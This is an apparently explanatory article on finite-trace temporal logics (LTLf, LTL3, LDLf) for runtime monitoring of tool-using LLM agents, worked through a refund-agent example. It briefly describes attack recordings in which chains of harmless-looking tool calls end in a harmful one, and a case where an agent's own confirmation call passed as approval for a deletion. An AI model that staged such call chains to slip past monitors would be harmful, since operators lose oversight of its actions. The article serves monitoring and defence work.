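# Finite-trace temporal logic for monitoring what agents do at runtime

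## What does it mean to check an agent's conduct against a rule while it is still running?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating rules about the order of events, such as that a payment must not precede its approval or that every request must eventually receive an answer. Computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify how programs should behave. Runtime verification is the field that checks such rules against what a system actually does, usually with a monitor, a program that reads the system's events one at a time and outputs a verdict. In 2026 several research groups applied both to agents built on large language models (LLMs), which use software tools to book travel, answer customers or move money. The standard temporal logic for this purpose defines truth only for infinite sequences of events, but an agent's session ends, and a monitor running during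 the session has read only the events so far.

### Agents, traces and rules about order

An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop with a set of tools, such as a database query, a payment function or an email account. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a framework for scoring how closely agents follow procedures, describes an agent as having four parts: the model, the tools, the environment in which the tools run, and a context window that holds the history so far. On each pass, the model generates some reasoning and proposes a tool call with a tool name and arguments. The environment executes the call, and the result goes into the context. In *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a guard for agents that work under company manuals, a special call, `done`, ends the loop.

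The loop produces a trace, which is a sequence of steps. Elkoussy and Perez record each step's tool, arguments and result, along with the step's position in the sequence. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning. A rule over such a trace covers what the agent did, regardless of its reasoning.

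Many useful rules apply to one call at a time, such as a ban on transfers above a set amount or on tools outside an approved list. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the violations organisations care about, including data leaks, tend to lie in sequences of steps. Their example is an agent that reads a database and then emails an outside address, two ordinary steps that together may amount to a leak. Access control is little help because most implementations grant or withhold a permission regardless of what the agent has done before, so an agent with a legitimate use for both permissions can take both steps. A content filter might catch a social security number in the email, but it cannot detect that the agent had opened a confidential deal file beforehand. The paper recommends human approval, with the caveat that something must determine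 when to ask for it and what it permits afterwards, which again requires a rule about order.

The argument is conceptual and not tested by experiments, but attack data are consistent with it. Kekatos and colleagues draw on STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking calls ending in a harmful one. Its creators report success rates above 90%. In such attacks, a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it.

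The order of actions matters even without an attacker. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) give the rule that authentication must precede data access in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies. They also note that many of the actions involved are irreversible. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs of an agent that answers questions about program code. In one run, the agent searches the code, reads a file and answers. In the other, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. Someone grading only the answers would rate the runs equally, although the second would fail if the code differed from what the model had memorised.

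### Propositions and temporal operators

To state such rules exactly, one first reduces every step to a list of yes-or-no facts, for instance "the agent calls the refund tool". The name for such a fact is an atomic proposition. In the formulation that Leucker, in *Teaching Runtime Verification*, gives for students, a specifier fixes a finite set of atomic propositions in advance, each step of a trace is the subset of them that are true at that step, and a trace is a sequence of such subsets. The subset may be empty, when nothing of interest happens. (Working out which propositions are true from raw messages and tool calls, known as labelling, can be as easy as reading a tool's name or as hard as judging whether a greeting was warm.)

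The temporal part goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on program correctness mostly considered programs that take an input, compute and stop, so correctness was a relation between the input and the final output. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems, which are not supposed to stop and so have no final output to check. He singled out two kinds of requirement: that a condition holds throughout the execution, and that whenever one situation arises, another will follow. To express them, he took two operators from philosophers' tense logic, G ("henceforth always") and F ("it will be"). For example, G(request → F grant) means that the operating system eventually grants every request.

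Linear temporal logic (LTL) grew from this paper. "Linear" means that a formula describes one sequence of steps, not a tree of alternatives. Besides the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), today's LTL has the following operators, where p and q may be atomic propositions or longer formulas.

| Formula | Reading | Holds at position i of an infinite trace if |
|---|---|---|
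| X p | next p | p holds at position i + 1 |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at position i or at some later one |
| G p | always p | p holds at position i and at every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at some position k, with k ≥ i, and p holds at every position from i up to but not including k |
| p W q | p weak until q | p U q holds at i, or G p holds at i |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first position, position 0. X and U are enough to define the other temporal operators. F p is short for true U p, G p is short for ¬F¬p, and W combines U with G as in the last row.

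"p until q" (U) requires q to happen eventually, while "p weak until q" (W) does not. Anand and colleagues use W for a travel manual's rule that the agent may not book a train or flight until it has checked the distance. An agent that never checks the distance may never book, but it hasn't broken the rule. U would also require the agent to make the check. The same manual forbids flights on routes under 500 km, which becomes G(short → G ¬flight), meaning that once a check has returned a short distance, no later step may book a flight on that route. An agent could obey both formulas by checking the distance and then stopping, so Anand and colleagues add a formula with F that requires a booking to succeed eventually.

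### A customer-service agent

The rest of the discussion uses the example of a customer-service agent that takes exactly one action per step. Four actions matter: *approve* (obtain approval for a refund), *refund* (pay the money), *log* (write an entry in the company's records) and *confirm* (tell the customer that the refund has gone through). Three rules apply.

- R1, no refund before approval: ¬refund W approve
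- R2, every refund is eventually confirmed: G(refund → F confirm)
- R3, the action after a refund is a log entry: G(refund → X log)

R1 has the same form as the travel rule and as a rule that Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, expect from customer-service businesses, not to ship a product until payment is confirmed. R1 is weaker than it may look because it imposes nothing after the first approval, so one approval permits any number of refunds. A company that wants a separate approval for each refund needs propositions tied to particular orders. Anand and colleagues do something similar with routes, so that a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal.

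R2 is Pnueli's request-and-answer pattern. It has no deadline. Alamdari and colleagues give the parallel case of an invoice that must eventually be paid, where paying at once and paying months later both comply. R2 also doesn't require a separate confirmation for each refund, so one confirmation after three refunds satisfies it for all three. R3 is much stricter about timing, since any other action directly after a refund breaks it, even the confirmation that R2 requires.

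Four short traces will serve as test cases:

- T1 = approve, refund, log, confirm
- T2 = approve, refund, log
- T3 = approve, refund
- T4 = refund

T2 and T3 are prefixes of T1. T2 is the trace a monitor has after the third step of that session, and T3 is the trace it has after the second. T4 comes from a different, worse session.

### Why check at runtime

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. It defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. Runtime verification is naturally compared with two older techniques, model checking and testing.

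Before a system runs, model checking examines every execution that a mathematical model of the system allows. If the refund agent were a conventional program with a manageable number of states, a model checker could establish that no execution contains a refund before an approval. A monitor checks only whether the current execution is acceptable, which often takes less computation. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states. Deciding whether one automaton accepts every sequence that another accepts is PSPACE-complete, and every known method can take exponential time. Checking whether an automaton accepts a single given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can be done efficiently.

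Model checking requires a model of the system, and the main obstacle for LLM agents is that nobody has one that captures what an LLM will do with arbitrary text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, judges it impractical at present to statically verify a whole pipeline that contains an LLM, and recommends runtime verification as a complement to static verification. Kaptein and colleagues add that the same agent may take different paths through the same task on different days, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. A monitor needs only the trace and can treat the agent as a black box. However, it checks only the session it observes, so finding no violation in one session does not prove that the next will comply.

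Testing, like monitoring, covers only a finite number of executions. A tester chooses the inputs and usually writes the expected outputs by hand, whereas a monitor is derived from a general rule and checks the system on whatever inputs it receives. Leucker and Schallhart therefore call runtime verification a form of passive testing, and describe a monitor left in the finished product as "testing forever". Even if an agent handles a hundred test conversations about refunds correctly, the next customer may phrase a request in a way no tester thought of, and a monitor can check that conversation too.

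An online monitor reads each step of a session as it happens, and should do so incrementally, without rereading the whole history each time. An offline monitor reads a finished log. Kekatos and colleagues worked only offline, replaying recorded sessions through an existing monitor without running any agent. One of their rules requires an approval before any destructive action, such as a deletion. In one STAC recording, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool that confirms the deletion, and then carries it out. The monitor reported no violation because the confirmation counted as approval. In another recording, the agent exports data with no approval in the log, and the monitor reported a violation of the corresponding rule for exports. Their rules check backward from the risky action for an earlier approval, while R1 checks forward from the start of the session, but both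 forms forbid the same thing.

Alamdari and colleagues call live checking *monitoring* and retrospective checking *auditing*. They note that a monitor can also be used as an auditor by running it on the first step of the log, then on the first two, and so on to the end. By the time an auditor finds T4 in a log, the refund has already been paid, whereas an online monitor placed between the agent and its tools could have stopped it. According to Dantas and colleagues, runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules on LLM agents, but its guarantees so far cover only single steps or short horizons. Rules such as R2 can span an entire session.

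### A finite piece of an infinite trace

An auditor also knows that the session is over, which is information an online monitor lacks. In T2, the agent has obtained approval, paid the refund and logged it, but has not told the customer. Those three recorded steps are the same whether or not the session has ended. A complaint under R2 would be premature while the session is running, since the agent may tell the customer in the next step, but once the session has closed that can no longer happen.

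LTL by itself cannot separate the two cases, because it is defined over infinite traces, where neither arises. Every position in an infinite trace has a successor, so there is always more time for an eventuality to come about. This was a reasonable idealisation for operating systems. To simplify a decision procedure for finite-state systems, Pnueli assumed that there were no halting states or deadlocks, which left only infinite executions to consider. That assumption fails in every session of an agent that ends its work with `done`.

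T4 looks easy to judge because it opens with a refund, and no later approval can change that. T1 looks easy too, since the agent seems to behave well throughout, but if the session continues, the fifth step might be another refund that the agent never logs. T3 is harder to judge because R3 requires a log entry at the position after the refund, and T3 has no such position.

Leucker's classification of runtime verification therefore distinguishes three kinds of input: finite traces that have terminated, finite traces that are still growing, and prefixes of infinite traces. Leucker and Schallhart work with prefixes of infinite traces. They keep the standard meaning of LTL and consider every possible continuation of the observed steps, so they need a verdict besides true and false. Anand and colleagues instead interpret their formulas on finite traces, as do Dantas and colleagues, who reason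 that an agent's plan is a finite sequence. This approach requires deciding what X log should mean at the last step of T3.

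## What does a temporal formula say about a trace that ends?

In T3, X log is usually considered false at the last step, because there is no later step at which the agent could have written the entry. This reading comes from LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces, which has the same syntax as LTL. Researchers in planning and business-process management had been reading LTL formulas over finite traces for years when De Giacomo and Vardi examined the practice in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). De Giacomo and Vardi gave the definition that later work mostly follows and found that some well-known formulas change meaning under it.

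### The definition of LTLf

A trace has n steps, at positions 0 to n − 1, where n is at least 1. The definition gives the condition for each kind of formula to hold at position i.

| Formula | Holds at position i of a finite trace if |
|---|---|
| p (an atomic proposition) | p is in the set of propositions true at step i |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold at i |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ both hold at i |
| X φ | i < n − 1, and φ holds at i + 1 |
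| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some position k, with i ≤ k ≤ n − 1, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k |

Only the clauses for X and U differ from those of LTL, and the only change is that they stop at position n − 1. At position i, X φ requires position i + 1 to lie inside the trace, and φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some position from i to n − 1. F, G and W keep their definitions, so F φ and G φ now concern only the positions from i to n − 1.

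Now suppose that T1 to T4 are complete sessions. R1 (¬refund W approve) is true on T1, T2 and T3 because approve holds at position 0. It is false on T4, where the refund comes at position 0 without an approval. R2 (G(refund → F confirm)) is true only on T1, where a confirmation at position 3 follows the refund at position 1. R3 (G(refund → X log)) is true on T1 and T2, where a log entry comes immediately after the refund. It is false on T3 and T4 because the refund is the last step, so the condition i < n − 1 fails and X log is false.

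R2 is false on T2 but true on T1, although T1 continues T2. LTLf treats each trace as complete, so a monitor needs a different kind of verdict while a session is still running.

### Strong next and weak next

X φ requires that a next step exists and that φ holds there, so X is called the strong next. The weak next, Xw, does not require a next step, so Xw φ holds at position i if φ holds at i + 1 or if i is the last position. Replacing X with Xw in R3 gives a more lenient version, G(refund → Xw log).

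| Rule | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | true | true | true | false |
| R2 | true | false | false | false |
| R3 with X | true | true | false | false |
| R3 with Xw | true | true | true | true |

The two versions of R3 disagree only when a session ends directly after a refund. If the agent had continued from T3 by confirming the refund without logging it, both versions would be false, because there would be a next step and it would not be a log entry.

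LTLf can also express that a step is the last one. The formula ¬X true, abbreviated *last*, holds at the last step and no other, because true holds at every step and so X true fails only when there is no next step. On an infinite trace, *last* never holds. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022) note in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* that Xw φ is equivalent to last ∨ X φ. It follows that X φ is equivalent to ¬last ∧ Xw φ, and that R3 with X is equivalent to R3 with Xw plus a further rule, G(refund → ¬last). Someone who writes R3 with X may not notice that they have also forbidden a refund as the final action of a session.

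In an example from Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, a delivery agent must charge at the step after its battery runs low, G(low → X charge), and a two-step trace ends with the battery low. The paper's method looks for minimal sets of observations that guarantee a violation. One such set contains only the observation that the battery was low at the last step. Charging at either step would not have prevented the violation, so whether the agent is at fault depends on why the session stopped.

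Negation turns one next into the other:

¬X φ ≡ Xw ¬φ

In LTLf, ¬X φ is equivalent to Xw ¬φ. Before the last position, both mean that φ is false at the next step. At the last position, both are true, because X φ is false there whatever φ is and Xw ¬φ is true by definition. Over infinite traces, X and Xw mean the same thing, so ¬X φ is also equivalent to X ¬φ. In LTLf, these two differ at the last position, where X ¬φ is false. Suppose the company forbids a refund directly after a log entry. G(log → ¬X refund) expresses only that prohibition, and it is true on T2, which ends with a log entry. G(log → X ¬refund) is false on T2 because it also requires the agent to do something else after every log entry.

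The operators F and G need different nexts as well, as Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart explain in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007). In LTL one can unfold both with X, splitting each into a condition on the present step and a condition on the rest. On finite traces the unfoldings are

F φ ≡ φ ∨ X F φ  and  G φ ≡ φ ∧ Xw G φ.

If φ has not happened by the last step, F φ should be false, and X makes it false because X requires a next step. If φ has held at every step, including the last, G φ should be true. G φ therefore uses Xw, since with X it would require a step after every step and could never be true on a finite trace.

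Not all software uses X for the strong next. Favorito (2020), in *A Standard Grammar for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, proposes X for the weak next and X[!] for the strong one. In a tool that follows this proposal, G(refund -> X log) is the lenient rule, so T3 passes.

### The empty trace

A session may also contain no steps, for instance when a customer opens a chat and leaves. The 2013 definition does not cover this case, because an empty trace has no position 0. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to empty traces, partly because they make monitors easier to combine. On the empty trace, atomic propositions and formulas whose main operator is X, F or U are false, since they need a step. Formulas whose main operator is Xw or G are true. R2 and R3 therefore hold, and R1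 holds because G ¬refund does, which seems right for an agent that has done nothing.

The extension treats any formula without temporal operators as a description of a step, with the odd result that refund and ¬refund are both false on the empty trace. For the same reason, Favorito's grammar has two constants for truth: `true`, which holds only if there is a step, and `tt`, which holds even when there is none.

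### Formulas that change their meaning

In LTL, GF p means that p holds infinitely often, and FG p means that p holds forever from some point on. The designer of a service that never stops might write GF log for "the agent keeps logging" and FG ¬refund for "the agent eventually stops paying refunds".

On finite traces, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. If GF p is true, F p holds at the last step, and since no steps follow, p must hold there. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, F p is true at every step, so GF p is true. FG p requires p to hold from some step through to the end, a stretch that always includes the last step and can consist of it alone. De Giacomo and Vardi write both formulas as F(last ∧ p) and conclude that nesting F and G directly inside each other is pointless in LTLf. GF log is therefore true on T2, which happens to stop at the log entry, and false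 on T1, where the agent made the same entry and then confirmed the refund. R2 avoids this problem because an implication separates its G from its F.

A more extreme case is G X true, which requires every step to have a successor. Every infinite trace satisfies it. The empty trace satisfies it trivially, but no other finite trace does, because the last step has no successor. Conversely, every non-empty finite trace satisfies F last, and no infinite trace does. Artale and colleagues use these two formulas to show that an equivalence valid on one kind of trace may fail on the other. This could cause errors when a program simplifies formulas. A program built for LTL may correctly replace G X true with true, but in a monitor for finite sessions that would turn a rule that every non-empty session violates into one that every session satisfies.

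Rules that are harmless one at a time can also become impossible in combination. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give a formula of this kind in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014). Applied to an agent, it might say that the agent makes at least one tool call, that a progress report follows every call, that another call follows every report, and that no step is both:

F call ∧ G(call → F report) ∧ G(report → F call) ∧ G(¬call ∨ ¬report)

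An agent that ran forever could satisfy the formula by alternating between calls and reports. In a session that ends, the final call or report is not followed by the event the formula requires, so every such session violates the formula.

Specifiers do copy formulas from one setting to the other. Declare, a language that describes business processes through temporal rules, took the inspiration for its patterns from a catalogue compiled for infinite traces. One pattern forbids task b directly after task a, in the form G(a → X ¬b). On finite traces this also forbids a as the last task, for the same reason that G(log → X ¬refund) is false on T2. De Giacomo and colleagues report that no informal description of the pattern in the Declare literature mentions this effect, and they repair it with the weak next. (They print the pattern with an equivalence sign instead of the arrow, but both the description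 and their own counterexample require the arrow.)

Experience with LTL does little to prevent mistakes about LTLf. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed three audiences that already knew LTL and found such mistakes, some of them by experts.

### When infinite-trace tools still give the right answer

Much software for temporal logic expects infinite traces, so people often pad finite ones. They add an artificial event, end, after the last real step and repeat it forever, with every other proposition false. T3 becomes approve, refund, end, end, and so on. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that padding does not work for every formula, although some of the Declare literature had assumed it did. They called a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if padding works for it, meaning that every finite trace satisfies the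 formula under LTLf exactly when the padded trace satisfies it under LTL.

The definition compares finite traces only with padded ones, not with all infinite traces. The formula about calls and reports is therefore insensitive, because no finite or padded trace satisfies it, even though an endlessly alternating trace would.

An ordinary LTL reasoner can test whether a formula is insensitive by comparing it with a translation that accounts for the padding. For example, the translation turns X φ into X(φ ∧ ¬end) and G φ into G(φ ∨ end), and applies the same rules inside φ. The original formula is insensitive if it is equivalent to its translation on all padded traces. Negations and conjunctions of insensitive formulas are also insensitive, so one can test a long rule piece by piece.

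R1, R2 and R3 are instances of Declare patterns that pass the test. R3 fails it if written with Xw. That version is true on T3 but false on the padded T3, because the step after the refund is end, where log is false. Only end is true at a padding step. When the next step is padding, "the next action must be a log entry" is therefore false, as it would be under X, and "the next action must not be a refund" is true, as it would be under Xw, whichever operator the specifier intended.

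De Giacomo and colleagues ran the test on eighteen Declare patterns with a model checker and reported that only the ban on b directly after a fails. That count looks too low. The pattern they list as *alternate precedence* gives a stricter form of R1, in which each refund needs a new approval:

(¬refund W approve) ∧ G(refund → X(¬refund W approve))

This is false on T3 under LTLf, because the refund is the last step and X fails there. It is true on the padded T3, because no second refund follows. The pattern *alternate succession* contains the same subformula and fails in the same way. If Xw replaces that X, the finite and padded readings give the same result, and the company has a usable rule against paying several refunds on one approval, though the rule still doesn't tie an approval to a particular order.

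### Other readings of a finite trace

Padding with end suits propositions that stand for actions. It works poorly for propositions that describe a state of affairs, such as "the customer is logged in". A customer may be logged in throughout a session, but the padding still makes G logged-in false. Planning researchers, whose propositions mostly describe states, commonly repeat the last state forever instead. Bauer and Haslum study this reading in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010). It keeps every equivalence of ordinary LTL, including ¬X φ ≡ X ¬φ, and it makes G logged-in true for that session.

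When the steps of a trace are actions, repeating the last one adds events that never happened. T3 becomes approve, refund, refund, refund, and so on, so a rule against two refunds in a row, G(refund → ¬X refund), is false even though the agent issued only one refund. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore consider repetition suitable for states and the end event more natural for actions. An agent's trace is likely to contain both tool calls and facts such as "the customer has passed the identity check", in which case neither extension is right for the whole trace. LTLf adds no steps, so it avoids having to choose between them.

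Eisner, Fisman and colleagues (2003), in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, consider traces that stop before the system has finished. Their examples come from hardware, where a simulation may run out of time or a reset may interrupt a computation. They note that a user may want a simulation to run long enough to meet every obligation, or may prefer to excuse those it had no time to meet. To cover such needs, they define three views of a formula. The neutral view agrees with LTLf. When the result depends on the missing part of the trace, the weak view counts the formula as true and the strong view counts it as false.

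The weak view counts both an atomic proposition and its negation as true beyond the end of the trace, and the strong view counts neither as true. X and U can refer to positions past the end, and negation switches views, so ¬φ holds weakly when φ does not hold strongly. F p therefore holds weakly on every finite trace, since p might still have occurred, and G p holds strongly on none, since p might still have failed. R2 is true in the weak view on all four test traces, including T4. It is false in the strong view on all four, including T1, because a fifth step could have been another refund that the agent never confirms. R1 has the same value in all three views because an approval or a refund at position 0 determines it.

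Bauer and colleagues remark that the field has no consensus on LTL over finite strings. They also describe FLTL, a logic that goes back to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck (1985). FLTL has X and Xw as separate basic operators. At the last position, every X formula is false and every Xw formula is true, so FLTL gives the same truth values as LTLf on non-empty traces. Bauer and colleagues object to relying on FLTL alone for a trace that is still growing, because it makes the formula `X true` false at the latest observed step, even though every continuation will make it true.

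The table compares the readings on a few cases. Its last row is the rule against two refunds in a row.

| Rule and trace | LTLf, FLTL, neutral view | Padded with end | Last state repeated | Weak view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 on T1 | true | true | true | true | false |
| R2 on T2 | false | false | false | true | false |
| R3 with Xw on T3 | true | false | false | true | false |
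| G(refund → ¬X refund) on T3 | true | true | false | true | false |

For a session that is known to be over, LTLf is the sensible default, because it evaluates the formula on only the steps that occurred. The weak view can excuse the missing confirmation in T2, which Xw can't do because it excuses only a missing next step and R2 has no X to weaken. Weakening F wouldn't help either, since every session would satisfy a version of F confirm that was waived whenever the session ended first. Excusing the missing confirmation is therefore a decision about how to read the whole formula, and it might depend on whether the agent finished or crashed.

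### What LTLf cannot express

A formula divides all finite traces into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so a logic can be measured by the sets of traces its formulas define. De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf defines the same sets as first-order logic over the positions of a trace. For example, R2 becomes "for every position x with a refund there is a position y, with x ≤ y, that has a confirmation". Star-free regular expressions also describe the same sets. They are built from single steps by union, concatenation and complement, without the star that stands for "any number of repetitions". Full regular expressions describe more sets, and are as powerful as finite automata and monadic second-order logic, which can also quantify over sets of positions.

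LTLf cannot count in cycles, so it cannot state, for instance, that a trace has an even number of steps. Suppose an agent has a tool that toggles an online shop's maintenance mode, and must leave the mode as it found it. The number of toggle calls then has to be even. For any LTLf formula, once there are enough toggles in a row, adding one more does not change whether the formula holds, so no formula can state the rule for sessions of every length.

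De Giacomo and Vardi introduced linear dynamic logic on finite traces, LDLf, to close this gap. It puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. ⟨ρ⟩φ means that some stretch of the trace starting now matches the expression ρ and that φ holds where the stretch ends. [ρ]φ means that φ holds at the end of every such stretch. In the version of LDLf that allows empty traces, the formula *end* holds once no steps remain, and the toggle rule is

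`⟨((¬toggle)*; toggle; (¬toggle)*; toggle)*; (¬toggle)*⟩end`

where the semicolon means "followed by" and the star "any number of times". The trace must consist of blocks with two toggles each, followed by steps without a toggle, and then be over. LDLf covers exactly the regular languages. It also covers everything in LTLf: F φ, for instance, becomes `⟨true*⟩(φ ∧ ¬end)`.

LDLf's extra power doesn't make it harder, in the worst case, to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula. A company might do this to check that its rules are compatible, and the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL, LTLf and LDLf. For LTLf, it drops to NP-complete when the traces have bounded length, according to Fionda and colleagues. Many agents run under a step limit, which bounds their traces.

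It is less clear how often anyone needs LDLf. LTLf can express the rule that De Giacomo and colleagues use to illustrate LDLf in their 2022 article, although they state that it cannot. The rule requires a person to obtain a new permission for each entry to a restricted area, and it can be written with Xw in the same form as the rule that requires a new approval for each refund. Even the toggle rule becomes expressible if each step also records whether maintenance mode is on. Assuming the mode starts off, F(last ∧ ¬on) then suffices, because the program that supplies the proposition *on* does the counting.

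### What counts as a step

R3 requires a log entry at the next step, and the examples so far have had exactly one agent action per step. Declare makes the same assumption about tasks. Recordings of LLM agents often include other events. Kekatos and colleagues include messages in their traces, and a log may also list each tool's result as a separate event. T2 might then read approve, refund, result, log. The agent's actions are the same, but R3 is now false, with both X and Xw, because the step after the refund is a result. R1 and R2 are unaffected, because adding steps without any of the four actions doesn't change the order of an approval and a refund or whether a confirmation follows.

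Chip designers meet a similar difficulty, since different parts of a circuit can run on different clocks. Among the extensions that make temporal logic usable in industry, Eisner and Fisman, in *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, treat clocked formulas, in which X refers to the next tick of a named clock. For an agent, one can obtain the same effect with a proposition *act* that is true at every step at which the agent acts:

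G(refund → X(¬act U log))

After a refund, the trace may contain any number of messages and results, but the next action must be a log entry.

Many agents can also issue several tool calls at once, and a recorder may put them into a single step. If refund and log occur together, R3 is false again, because the log entry comes at the same step as the refund and not at the next. R1, by contrast, is too permissive. A step that contains both approve and refund satisfies ¬refund W approve, since the formula only forbids refunds at steps before the approval. An agent that requests approval and sends the refund in parallel, without waiting for an answer, would pass. The formula ¬refund W (approve ∧ ¬refund) rules this out by requiring the approval to come at a strictly earlier step than the refund. In R2, F includes the present step, so a confirmation sent together with the refund counts. Artale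 and colleagues define their basic operators to look only at strictly later steps, so a formula copied unchanged from their notation into LTLf could give a different answer.

Finally, it matters whether the end of the session counts as a step. If the recorder includes the closing call to `done`, T3 becomes approve, refund, done. The refund now has a next step, which is not a log entry, so R3 is false even with Xw. GF log, which was true on T2, is false on every trace that ends in `done`. The lenient version of R3 would then have to allow `done` explicitly, as in G(refund → X(log ∨ done)).

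## What can a monitor conclude before the trace has ended?

A monitor could apply LTLf mid-session by treating each prefix as the whole session. For R2 (every refund is eventually confirmed), it would then output true, false, false and true after the four steps of T1, although the agent does nothing wrong. An operator who ended the session at the first "false", right after the refund, would prevent the confirmation and so cause a violation of R2.

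Another weakness is that "false" can be temporary or permanent. R1 and R2 are both false on T4, the session that opens with a refund. The agent can still make R2 true by confirming the refund, but nothing it does later can make R1 true. "True" is ambiguous in the same way. After the first step of T1, all three rules are true, but only R1 is certain to stay true.

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart illustrate this with a fault in C++ programs. These programs create some objects before their main function starts, in an order that the language leaves open, so a thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The rule ¬spawn U init forbids this. The outcome is permanently settled once a thread starts before initialisation, which violates the rule, or initialisation happens first, which satisfies it. Until then, the monitor should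 report an inconclusive result, because a tester who reads "true" wants to know whether the rule really holds or a violation could still come.

### Impartiality and anticipation

One early proposal was to restrict the syntax so that no formula could require anything of the future, which would exclude both R2 and R3. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) kept the full syntax in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, an expanded version of their 2007 paper, and set four requirements for a semantics of growing traces. Two preserve familiar features of LTL: X φ should require a next step at which φ holds, and a formula and its negation should receive different, complementary verdicts. The other two concern the future.

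- *Impartiality*: a prefix receives the verdict true (or false) only if the formula is true (or false) on every infinite continuation.
- *Anticipation*: if the formula has the same truth value on every infinite continuation, the prefix receives that verdict immediately.

In an early abstract, Bauer and colleagues phrase impartiality as "say true or false only, if the future does not matter". Anticipation is the converse, which requires a monitor to output true or false whenever the future does not matter. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A monitor that always outputs "inconclusive" is impartial, and one that outputs true or false even when the outcome is open can still be anticipatory.

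A semantics with only two truth values cannot be impartial, because it must assign true or false to `X log` at the end of T3, where both outcomes are still possible. LTLf also fails anticipation, because it assigns false to `X true` at the latest step of a trace that is still growing.

Anticipation may require reasoning about several rules together. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must not send a confirmation once it has frozen the customer's account:

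G(freeze → G ¬confirm)

A session now runs approve, refund, freeze. The agent has not broken the new rule, but it can satisfy R2 only by sending a confirmation, which would break the new rule. Since no continuation satisfies both rules, an anticipatory monitor for their conjunction outputs false at the third step. Separate monitors for the two rules would each report that the outcome is open, so a company that monitors its rules one at a time may miss when it becomes impossible to satisfy them all.

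### LTL3

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had proposed a three-valued semantics, LTL3, in 2006. It keeps the syntax of LTL and treats a prefix as the beginning of an unknown infinite trace. Let u be a finite prefix, φ a formula and uσ the infinite trace that starts with u and continues with σ. The verdict [u ⊨ φ]₃ is

- true, if uσ ⊨ φ for every infinite trace σ;
- false, if uσ ⊭ φ for every infinite trace σ;
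- inconclusive, otherwise.

Here ⊨ is ordinary LTL satisfaction, and each step of σ may be any subset of the atomic propositions. A prefix with the verdict true is a good prefix of φ, and one with the verdict false is a bad prefix. The terms come from Kupferman and Vardi (2001).

LTL3 is impartial and anticipatory by construction. Every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, so a final verdict never changes. A correct LTL3 monitor outputs false at the shortest bad prefix of the trace. For R1, T4 is a bad prefix and the single step *approve* is a good prefix. For R3, the prefix *approve*, *refund*, *confirm* is bad because the action after the refund is not a log entry.

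LTL3 also gives the same verdict to any two formulas that are equivalent in ordinary LTL. For example, G(log → ¬X refund) and G(log → X ¬refund) differ on T2 under LTLf, but LTL3 always gives them the same verdict because they have the same truth value on every infinite trace. A program can therefore simplify a formula using the laws of LTL without changing the monitor's output.

The drawback is that the verdict is often "inconclusive". For R2 it always is, because any trace so far could continue with refunds forever and no further confirmation, which violates R2, or with confirmations forever, which satisfies it. LTL3 also gives the same verdicts for R1 whether it uses W or U, even though the U version requires the agent to obtain approval at some point even if it pays no refund. Both versions are inconclusive until either an approval occurs with no earlier refund, which makes them true,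 or a refund occurs before any approval, which makes them false. A specifier who confused the two operators would therefore not discover the mistake from an LTL3 monitor.

### LTL3 from its parts

LTLf defines the truth of a formula in terms of the truth of its parts, but LTL3 has no such rule for its three verdicts. After one step of a trace, X log, X ¬log and X confirm are all inconclusive. X log ∨ X ¬log is true, because one of the two must hold, while X log ∨ X confirm is inconclusive. A truth table would need a single entry for "inconclusive or inconclusive", but these two cases require different entries. Bauer and colleagues concluded that LTL3 has no inductive definition.

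*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2024) shows that this conclusion holds only if the meaning of a formula is a verdict. The paper instead assigns each formula φ two sets of traces, which may be finite or infinite. T(φ) contains the traces that are enough to establish φ, and F(φ) contains those that are enough to refute it. A prefix has the verdict true if it is in T(φ), false if it is in F(φ), and inconclusive if it is in neither.

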